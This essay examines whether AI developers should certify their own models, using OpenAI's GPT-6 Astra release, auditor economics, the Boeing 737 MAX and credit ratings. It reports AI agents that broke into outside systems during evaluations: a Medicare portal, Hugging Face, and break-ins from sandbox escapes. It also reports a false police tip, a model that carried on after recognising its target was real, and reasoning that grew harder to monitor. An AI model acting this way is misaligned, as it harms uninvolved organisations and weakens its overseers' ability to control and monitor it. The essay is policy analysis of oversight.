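# Independent AI safety auditors: should the developer of an AI system also certify it?

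## What does it mean to separate making AI from certifying it?

An independent AI safety auditor is an organisation that checks an AI system, or the company that builds it, against stated criteria and reports its conclusion to people outside that company. The case for such auditors rests on the general idea that whoever makes a product and profits from its use should not also vouch for its safety. Most assurances about an AI system's safety now come from its developer, which tests the model, writes the safety report and chooses the release date. People disagree about how much of that work should move elsewhere and what would make an outside body actually independent.

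A release from September 2026 shows how a developer currently judges its own model. On 1 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of its tests on the unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's own rules. In the same document, it judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. With production safeguards off, Sol tried in 56% of those tests and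 Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's.

In OpenAI's approval process for GPT-6 Astra, everyone with the power to stop the release worked for the company or sat on its board. Under the April 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI also determined Astra's risk levels itself. One outside body, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined how easily a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the model, the institute had limited time, could not complete its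 tests of Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

OpenAI may well have judged correctly. It held back parts of Astra's development for several weeks to strengthen its protections and published unflattering findings. But an outsider who wants to know whether the safeguards suffice has to take the word of the company that sells the model.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

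*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines useful terms for checking frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is narrower and determines whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Unlike an evaluation, which can end with a measurement, an audit must therefore reach a conclusion. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from a larger audit market, so their recommendations call for more caution than their definitions.

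Certification adds a public statement that a system has met criteria fixed in advance. Defining the certifier broadly, as whoever makes the statement on which others rely, fits the facts better than a narrow definition. In the broad sense, OpenAI certified Astra when it wrote that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, whatever it called the document. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, quotes a narrower definition under which only an independent body can certify, which would make self-certification a contradiction in terms. If a government requires a certificate before release, certification becomes licensing. NTIA considered it impractical to require this for all AI systems and recorded the worry that it would favour established companies over new ones.

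Product testers also sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. The maker carries out a first-party assessment. A buyer, or someone else with an interest in using the product, carries out a second-party assessment. A third party has neither role. OpenAI's tests of Astra were first-party and UK AISI's were third-party. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes something close to a second-party assessment. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models to customers, found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. These labels don't show how much the assessor depends on the developer, though. A firm that the developer picks, briefs, pays and can replace next year is still commonly called a third party.

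### What a certificate can cover

The smallest thing anyone can certify is a single output. For example, a radiologist confirms a tumour that an AI system has marked on a scan, or an engineer approves a code change that a model has written. The question is narrow, and a biopsy result or running the software often answers it. Each check takes a skilled person's time, so checking every output is hard where models produce work faster than people can read it. The person who approves the output is usually independent of the AI's developer but works for a hospital or a software company that wants the work finished.

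A certificate for a model is based on a sample of its outputs but also covers outputs that nobody has seen yet. It also goes out of date quickly. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold.

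They also argue that auditors should look at the company as a whole: how it trains models, guards them and makes safety decisions. A model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents running a cyber evaluation compromised an outside organisation's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. A check at release could not have prevented the incident. Certifying the company is not enough either, because a careful company can still release a flawed model.

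### Four dimensions of independence

Structural independence is separation that an outsider can confirm from share registers, contracts, bylaws and statutes, without guessing at anyone's motives. It has four dimensions. Ownership concerns who holds a stake in the certifier and what else they own, since investors who also hold shares in the developer profit from its success. Income concerns who chooses and pays the certifier, and what share of its revenue it would lose if one client left. Governance concerns who appoints and dismisses the people who sign certificates, who sets the scope of their work and who decides what the public sees. Lawmakers tightened the equivalent rules for financial audits after the energy company Enron collapsed. Legal exposure concerns who can sue, fine or disqualify the certifier for a wrong statement, and whether it has the money to pay.

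The table places five kinds of assessor on these dimensions. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is an invited evaluator, and Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells AI assurance, is a paid audit firm. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), discussed who audits the AI auditors in *Schellman CEO*, which discloses the firm's business in the field. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or approves to assess developers. Many of its entries in the table depend on the statute that creates it.

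| Assessor | Ownership | Income | Governance | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Part of the developer | Salaries, often shares, from the developer | Management can overrule it | None of its own; the developer answers for it |
| Invited evaluator | Separate, often non-profit | Donations, grants or public money, sometimes developer fees | Own board, but the developer controls access and can influence scope and publication | Usually slight, since it seldom certifies anything |
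| Paid audit firm | Separate private owners | Fees from the developer, which can change firms | Own board; a contract with the developer sets the scope | Claims under the contract, loss of accreditation |
| Licensed IVO | Separate; a licence can forbid shared ownership | Depends on the statute; may still be developer fees | Own board, under a public licensing body | Loss of licence; lawsuits, unless the law grants a liability shield |
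| Government institute | The state | Public budget | Ministers or agency heads | Hard to sue; answers to the legislature |

An organization can fit more than one row of the table. UK AISI is a government institute, but it evaluated Astra by invitation, with the access and time its arrangement with OpenAI allowed.

An assessor needs resources, competence and access as well as independence. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 study by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues of nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, compares types of auditor on all four. Internal auditors serve private interests, but they know the product and have ready access and resources. Auditors selected by the company they audit bring specialised experts and flexible capacity, but they have a reason to be lenient so that the company will choose them again. Public bodies face public scrutiny, but they are slow to shift resources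 and have to build up expertise. The paper calls these profiles idealised and notes that many government-appointed auditors have conflicts of their own, for instance because they also sell consulting. Still, the pattern complicates the case for separation, because the internal team is the least independent of these assessors but the closest to the evidence.

Separation can also be partial. Stein and colleagues split an audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A developer could run tests that someone else designed and have a third body judge the results. With Astra, UK AISI collected some of the evidence and OpenAI did the judging.

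The four dimensions also do not capture every doubt about an assessor. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some outside evaluators had been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. A certifier could have its own owners, income, board and liability and still hold convictions that a developer or a government distrusts.

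### The argument in premises

The argument for a separate certifier runs as follows.

1. People outside the developer rely on statements that AI outputs are safe, cannot check those statements themselves, and bear part of the harm when they are wrong.
2. The developer gains when people use its outputs, and so gains from a favourable verdict.
3. That interest distorts verdicts often enough to matter, and internal teams and promises of impartiality do not reliably correct it.
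4. An outside certifier that the developer owns, chooses, pays or can dismiss takes on much of the same interest.
5. Separate ownership, income, governance and legal exposure remove most of that interest and give the certifier something to lose if it is wrong.
6. A certifier separated in this way can still get the access, staff and skill to judge well.
7. The gain in reliable verdicts is worth the cost in money and delay.

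Whoever produces consequential AI outputs should not also certify that those outputs are safe. The certifier needs its own owners, income, board and legal liability.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. The third is an empirical claim about how often and how badly an interest distorts judgement, and the existence of a conflict of interest does not prove it. People who would rather strengthen internal teams can reject the third premise, or accept it and reject the sixth by arguing that outsiders will always know less. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes a related problem, which is that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

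People who agree on the other premises disagree about the fifth. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in the model evaluations most critical to safety, and would leave governance and security audits largely to private firms. Their study did not measure how well the nine regimes worked, so it supports this division only by analogy. The seventh premise could fail even with an honest auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

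The argument for a separate certifier does not address whether developers should be required to accept one. They might do so voluntarily, through commitments like the White House accord of September 2026, or only under a statute such as the proposed FRONTIER Act.

### No one should judge their own case

The principle behind the argument is much older than AI. A Roman imperial law of 376 forbade anyone to judge their own cause. The best-known English statement of the principle comes from the case of Thomas Bonham, whom the College of Physicians in London had fined and imprisoned for practising without its licence. The College kept half of such fines, and in 1610 the judge Edward Coke held that its censors could not be both judges and parties. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside rulings by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, in favour of a canal company in which he held shares. The Lords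 did so because he owned the shares, even though they did not believe the shares had influenced him.

That second case is the closer precedent for structural independence, because the rule depended on what Cottenham owned, regardless of his honesty. The analogy is limited because a court's judgment binds the losing side, whereas makers have always vouched for ordinary goods, and buyers who find a defect can return them or sue. The analogy is strongest where the harm falls on people other than the buyer or is discovered late.

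### Who decides on releases in late 2026

Most frontier model releases follow the same pattern as Astra's. The developer tests the model against its own frontier AI framework, invites a few outsiders to run tests, publishes a system card and decides whether to release the model. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cyber evaluations. It also reported METR's outside testing alongside its own. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access any user has, and that those with more usually worked under confidential contracts.

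Developers do sometimes decide not to release their own models. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of safety concerns. Governments intervene case by case. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the US administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer.

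In a blunter intervention on 12 June, the government placed Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 under export controls after learning of Amazon's bypass that day. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. It could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after it had trained a new filter against the bypass and the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic maintains that many weaker models could find the same software flaws, which would make the original alarm excessive. It also concedes that neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for judging how serious such a bypass is.

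## Why not let developers certify their own systems?

Self-certification can fail in three ways. The developer bears only part of the harm its system might cause, so it may accept a risk that others would refuse. It also knows more about the system than the people relying on its word, so they can't tell a sound certificate from an empty one. And people who want a particular result tend to read the evidence as supporting it, even when they mean to be fair. These problems need different remedies. For instance, making a company pay for all the harm it causes would correct its incentives but do little about a team that sincerely believes a dangerous model is safe.

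### How much risk is worth taking?

Suppose that releasing a model is worth $100 million, all of which goes to the developer. A failure would cost society $2 billion in total, and the developer would bear 20% of that, or $400 million, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. On average, the developer gains from release if the probability of failure is below 25% (100/400), but society as a whole gains only if it is below 5% (100/2,000).

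At a failure risk of 10%, the developer can expect to gain 60 while society can expect to lose 100. This can happen even if everyone is honest and agrees that the risk is 10%. The developer and society would still disagree about whether that risk is acceptable, and a developer that certifies its own system decides by its own threshold.

The gap depends on who gets the benefits. If release were worth 500 to society, including the developer's 100, society would also gain at any risk below 25%, so there would be no conflict. The conflict arises only when the developer's share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. This is likely in a catastrophe, where the losses could exceed everything the company owns. It is less likely for everyday defects, which mostly annoy paying customers who can leave.

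The developer's incentive also depends on its chance of getting caught. If there is only an even chance that anyone will trace a failure to the developer, its expected loss from a failure falls from 400 to 200, and it gains from release at any risk of failure below 50%.

### What outsiders can't see

Suppose two developers have the same costs and benefits, but the careful one's model has a 2% risk of failure and the careless one's has a 20% risk. Both announce that their risk is under 5%. The careless developer has a reason to make this claim because it still expects to gain 20 from release. Releasing the safer model would benefit society by 60 on average, and releasing the other would harm it by 300. An outsider who cannot tell them apart faces an average risk of 11% and does best to refuse both, even though the safer one is worth releasing. The careful developer therefore has its own reason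 to want a checker whom outsiders believe.

Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* compares users of AI to Americans who bought canned meat before the food law of 1906. Those buyers could not see what was in the can, and by the time they fell ill they could not trace the cause. Forum AI evaluates AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. It also cites Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937 because it contained a chemical close to antifreeze. The manufacturer had tested it for appearance, fragrance and flavour but not for safety, so it had no damning result to hide. A developer that certifies its own system likewise chooses what to test for, and readers of its safety report have trouble noticing which tests are missing.

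### Honest people who lean

The best evidence that a person's role can bias their honest judgement comes from accounting. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The others read that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in the company. All decided whether the company's accounts complied with the rules. Auditors told they worked for the company approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor.

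The gap is modest, and both groups rejected most of the accounts, but a single line of instructions about an imaginary client was enough to produce it. The auditors also had good reason to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". When they valued the items in the accounts themselves, the company's auditors again favored it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

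A second experiment tested whether people could drop the bias when paid to be accurate. Moore and his co-authors recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their side, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned a bonus if it came close to the $14 million set by a panel of professors. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

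The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat fee, some a share of the result and some the prospect of future business from their client. This made no significant difference to the private valuations. In a third experiment every agent received a flat fee and the same bias appeared, so working for someone with an obvious preference was enough to cause it.

A developer's safety team is in a similar position. It works for a company that wants to release its model, and much of the evidence is open to interpretation. No jailbreak score could settle whether Astra's safeguards were "sufficient", for example. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002, according to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, that very little ambiguity is enough to allow biased judgements, and that requiring auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest could make the bias worse. In *Conflicts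 of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far such conflicts have compromised them.

If they are right, liability cannot solve the whole problem. Making the developer in the worked example pay for all 2,000 of the harm would lower its threshold to 5%. But if the true risk were 8% and its team sincerely estimated 4%, the company would still release the model, and society would lose 60 on average. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony given to the US securities regulator, declares attempts at deterrence "doomed to failure" because the bias is unconscious. That claim is too strong, because the experiments offered a bonus of a few dollars, a much weaker incentive than the threat of losing a career, and 56 agents split across three pay schemes are too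 few to show that money has no effect.

None of the participants in these experiments was an AI engineer, and the auditors in the first one were outsiders hired by a client. The results therefore count against outside auditors paid by the developer at least as much as against internal teams. The same applies to credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers pay.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation has let manufacturers' employees do certification work for decades. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), doesn't have the staff to check every detail of every aircraft, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to make many of the findings. It had handed much of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and managed them.

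The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. It described several cases in which Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information to the agency, sometimes after raising a concern inside Boeing. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee also criticised the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

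Forum AI takes the crashes as proof that self-certification fails once economic pressure outweighs the incentive to be safe. All three mechanisms could have played a part, but the official findings most closely match the second, since they show that Boeing withheld information from the FAA. The FAA was already a separate certifier with the power to refuse approval, but its independence did little good where it depended on Boeing for the facts.

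Congress responded in December 2020 by tightening delegation, but did not end it. The new law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and penalises companies that interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA itself took over final inspection and certification of every new MAX in 2019 and every new 787 in 2022. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the 2020 law found that Boeing's reorganised programme still left room for retaliation against employees who act for the FAA, for example through their pay.

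The FAA has since begun to return some of this work to Boeing. It renewed Boeing's delegation for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing the final certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

Even after 346 people died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, American lawmakers and regulators decided that certification by a manufacturer's own employees could be acceptable under close supervision. That partly supports the case for strengthening AI developers' internal teams. But the FAA writes the standards, approves the people who certify and can take the authority back, as it did in 2019. No US agency has comparable control over how AI developers certify their models.

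### Two late disclosures in 2026

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one, running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after going back over billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed the government agency that runs the portal, using an address meant for tips from the public, and wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

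Almost eight weeks passed before OpenAI had the breach on record, and another 29 days before it told the agency. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the company wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to be thorough is understandable, but the weakness was still there when the agency's staff tested the portal in mid-September. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government server that the server's owner did not know about, and any harm from it would have fallen mainly on Australians.

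The Australian side was also slow. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nonetheless complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

Anthropic's case was smaller. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying it might have information on one of the cases. The site's records had the tip marked as spam, and it never reached the police. The police learned of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its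 unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, which includes both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to report.

Both companies later published these cases themselves. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have responded better. Anthropic covered the form submissions on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. That judgement looks fair for a tip that ended up in a spam folder, but Anthropic still decided for itself how serious its incidents were and how much detail to publish.

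In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who heads the advocacy group Fathom, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield credit OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing earlier hacking incidents but argue that the public knows of them only because the companies chose to speak. The article, which supports the FRONTIER Act, slightly overstates the case, because it also mentions that Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity in its systems. The argument fits the Medicare portal and the police tip better, because the people affected in those cases had noticed nothing.

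It is less clear that a separate certifier would have helped. An auditor who examined OpenAI in May could not have reported a breach that happened in June. A legal duty to notify victims within days would have addressed the 29-day delay more directly, and it could apply to developers that still certify their own models. The two cases are stronger evidence that developers should not control whether and when bad news is disclosed than that they misjudge the safety of their models.

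### The case for internal assessment

The same incidents are some of the best evidence for internal teams. Only OpenAI had the records that revealed the Medicare breach. In July Anthropic began looking for cases in which Claude had escaped onto the internet during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all such tests on the first day and had identified three break-ins by the second. The two victims it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. An outside auditor would have needed the same transcripts, the tools to search them and the authority to halt the tests. It would probably have spent the first week negotiating for access.

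Defenders of self-assessment can also point out that developers face consequences for their mistakes. OpenAI had to apologise to a national government, and its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October (*OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, The Straits Times, 2026). A company that sells to governments and hospitals has a lot to lose from a reputation for recklessness. If courts also make it pay for the harm it causes, the gap between the 25% and 5% thresholds in the worked example narrows.

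This is a serious defence, but reputation and liability only penalise a developer once somebody outside knows what happened. OpenAI's embarrassment in Australia followed from a report it made itself, and it might have suffered none had it stayed silent. The penalties are therefore weakest where the developer knows most. They can also come too late. Boeing stood to lose an enormous amount from a crash, but that prospect did not prevent two crashes, after which the MAX was grounded for 20 months.

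The claim that insiders know best also needs qualifying. Anthropic's July search missed a batch of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff came across the batch in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in there, from January. Anthropic's staff made the discovery using the company's own access, but they were preparing for an outsider's review at the time.

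In its July account, Anthropic had also described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. It explained that its instructions had told Claude there was no internet connection, which a misconfiguration had made false. It also admitted that one model had carried on after recognising that its target was real. A neutral reviewer might well have reached the same verdict. But the question was ambiguous, Moore's auditors leaned towards their client on questions of this kind, and the milder answer suited Anthropic.

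These arguments strongly support having insiders gather most of the evidence, but offer much less support for letting them judge the results. The two jobs can be separated, as Stein and colleagues suggest when they divide an audit into stages.

### Does self-governance fail by definition?

Sawaf (2026) makes a more fundamental objection to self-assessment in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, which calls governance "reflexive" when it is tied to the party it is supposed to govern. People can photograph themselves, but they can't referee, license or audit themselves, because these activities consist of a judgement by someone else. A driver who issues their own licence is unlicensed, however well they drive. On this view, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's equivalent are good internal risk management but don't count as governance, because the developer sets the thresholds,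 runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough.

Sawaf then asks whether each existing approach could handle the full range of threats, from a harmful answer to a single user up to an AI system that takes dangerous actions on its own. Sawaf finds that none could, because each relies on the developer's cooperation, which becomes less dependable as the stakes rise. Sawaf grants that insiders have skills, speed and access that outsiders lack. To combine access with independence, Sawaf proposes that an outside body run a separate layer between the AI system and its users, check everything that passes through and block what breaks the rules.

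The argument overreaches because it rests on a definition, and a definition cannot show how often self-assessment goes wrong. Amateur tennis players call their own lines, and most matches end without a dispute. The number of wrong calls and the harm they do matter more than whether this counts as refereeing. The test is also pass or fail, so an arrangement that prevented nine out of ten disasters would fail just like one that prevented none.

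Sawaf puts outside regulation and independent audits in the same category as self-governance, because they also need the developer to grant access. By that standard, almost every inspector would fall into that category. A tax inspector also depends on records that the taxpayer keeps, but the law punishes people who hide them. Requiring a developer to cooperate under threat of a penalty is different from relying on voluntary access that it can withdraw.

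Mature industries tend to combine internal work with outside control, so the historical precedents are less clear-cut than the paper suggests. Sawaf claims that every comparable field has learned to refuse self-governance, and cites courts, financial audits, bank supervision, drug approval and professional licensing. The list omits aviation, where regulators still delegate some certification work to manufacturers. Under the Basel III rules, which Sawaf cites as a case of independent supervision, many large banks calculate part of their capital requirement with their own risk models, which a supervisor must approve.

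The proposed layer is untested, and Sawaf leaves testing it to later research. It would also sit between a model and its users, whereas the Medicare breach and the police tip both came from agents that a developer was running internally. To catch those incidents, the outside body would also have to monitor training and testing, which would be far more intrusive.

One of Sawaf's points holds despite all of these objections. Even if an internal team caught every fault, people outside the company could not confirm that it had, because their only evidence would be the team's own report. Better tests and more careful staff cannot solve this problem, so someone outside the company has to be able to check the verdict.

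## Is an outside auditor independent if the developer chooses and pays it?

An outside audit firm has its own owners and board, but the developer that hires it also decides whether to hire it again. In the experiment by Moore and his co-authors, auditors' judgments leaned towards a hypothetical client that would never pay them, and real auditors also have future fees to consider.

### What honesty costs an auditor

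*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives the standard account of those fees. An auditor spends heavily in its first year learning how a client works. Later audits cost it less, while a new firm would have to learn everything from the start, so the existing auditor can charge more than its costs without losing the client. DeAngelo split audit quality into the chance that the auditor finds a problem and the chance that it then reports the problem. The prospect of future fees can make an auditor less likely to report problems, even if it is excellent at finding them.

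Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 2 million a year from a client that would stay for five more years after a favorable report. Ignoring interest, the relationship is worth 10 million. If an unfavorable report has a 50% chance of ending it, honesty costs the auditor 5 million on average. If leniency has a 10% chance of being discovered and the penalty would be 20 million, leniency costs only 2 million on average. Honesty becomes the less expensive choice only when the chance of detection exceeds 25% (5/20).

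The result depends heavily on how easily the client can leave. If a rival auditor is ready to take over and an unfavorable report has a 90% chance of losing the client, honesty costs the auditor an expected 9 million, and the chance of detection needed to deter a false report rises to 45%. If the client could not leave, honesty would cost nothing, and any chance of detection would be enough.

DeAngelo was more optimistic about client-paid auditors than this example suggests, because an auditor caught being lenient can lose its other clients too. Suppose the auditor has ten more clients of the same size, worth 100 million in total, and would lose 40% of that business if caught. The penalty rises from 20 million to 60 million and the threshold falls to about 8%, so an auditor with a 10% chance of being caught now earns more by being honest. DeAngelo therefore expected large audit firms, which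 depend less on any one client, to be more independent than small ones.

The risk of losing other clients may do little to keep an auditor strict in frontier AI. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a specialised auditor might depend on two or three of them for most of its income. Those clients also have to want a strict auditor. A company that sells shares has a reason to drop a discredited accountant, because investors will doubt its figures. An AI developer has the same reason only if its customers, insurers or the courts care who signed the certificate. A lenient AI auditor may also escape notice, because catching one usually requires the model to fail and somebody to trace the failure to a flaw that a careful auditor would have found.

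### Shopping for a verdict

A client can get a flattering result even when no auditor yields to pressure, by approaching several auditors and publishing only the opinions it likes. In finance, this is called rating shopping, and borrowers do it with credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts.

Suppose honest AI auditors wrongly pass an unsafe model 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer with an unsafe model that hires one auditor has a 10% chance of a pass. If it can try up to three auditors and keep quiet about the failures, it has a 27% chance. The certificate is then much less reliable than the auditor's record suggests, even though each auditor is as accurate as before.

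Shopping for a favorable verdict works only if the client can suppress unfavorable ones. According to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), suppression is difficult for ordinary American corporate bonds because the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), rate nearly all publicly issued ones whether or not the issuer pays. It is easier for complicated securities built from mortgages and other loans, because agencies cannot rate those from public data and an issuer can block an unwanted rating by withholding information. A frontier model is closer to the complicated securities, since an outsider can learn little about its training or internal safeguards without the developer's help.

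Researchers disagree about how much companies shop for favourable ratings on their bonds. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of the years 2002 to 2008 that found no support for it. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* contains evidence of it. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies biased in the issuer's favour, and issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale. The pattern was strongest for complex bonds. Bonds with inflated ratings defaulted more often, but investors recognised the bias and demanded higher interest. People who might be harmed by a cyberattack by someone else's AI system have no comparable way to charge for the risk.

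### When bond issuers began to pay

Rating agencies first sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying, the agencies began charging issuers instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years the same bond could have one rating paid for by investors and another paid for by its issuer.

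Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's charged issuers throughout the period, so its ratings serve as a comparison, because a general change in the economy or in bond quality should have moved both agencies' ratings.

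The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, a saving that Jiang and colleagues estimate at $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which a change in its general method would not easily explain.

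The higher ratings may still have been more informative. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switches and reaches a conclusion more favourable to issuer payment. An issuer that pays the agency under contract has more reason to share private information with it. After the change, issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones, and the more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits.

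These findings conflict less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues compared the level of S&P's ratings with that of Moody's, which was already charging issuers, so their comparison can't establish which level was correct. Payment may have made S&P more favorable to issuers and also given it better information. The same could happen in AI. If a developer opened its systems only to an auditor under contract, a slightly generous auditor with good access could be more useful than an impartial one working from public documents. This is a reasonable argument for developer-paid audits, but it depends on developers being free to refuse access to anyone else.

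### What competition does to auditors

Competition normally forces firms to improve their product, and policymakers hoped it would improve credit ratings too. But the agencies' paying customers want high ratings, which may not be accurate.

Becker and Milbourn tested the effect using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much more in some industries than in others. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in air, water, truck and pipeline transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how Moody's and S&P behaved in industries where Fitch had become a serious rival and in those where it had not.

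Credit ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or about one in nine after comparing each firm with itself over time and accounting for its finances. The ratings also became worse at separating safe firms from risky ones. In one calculation, firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

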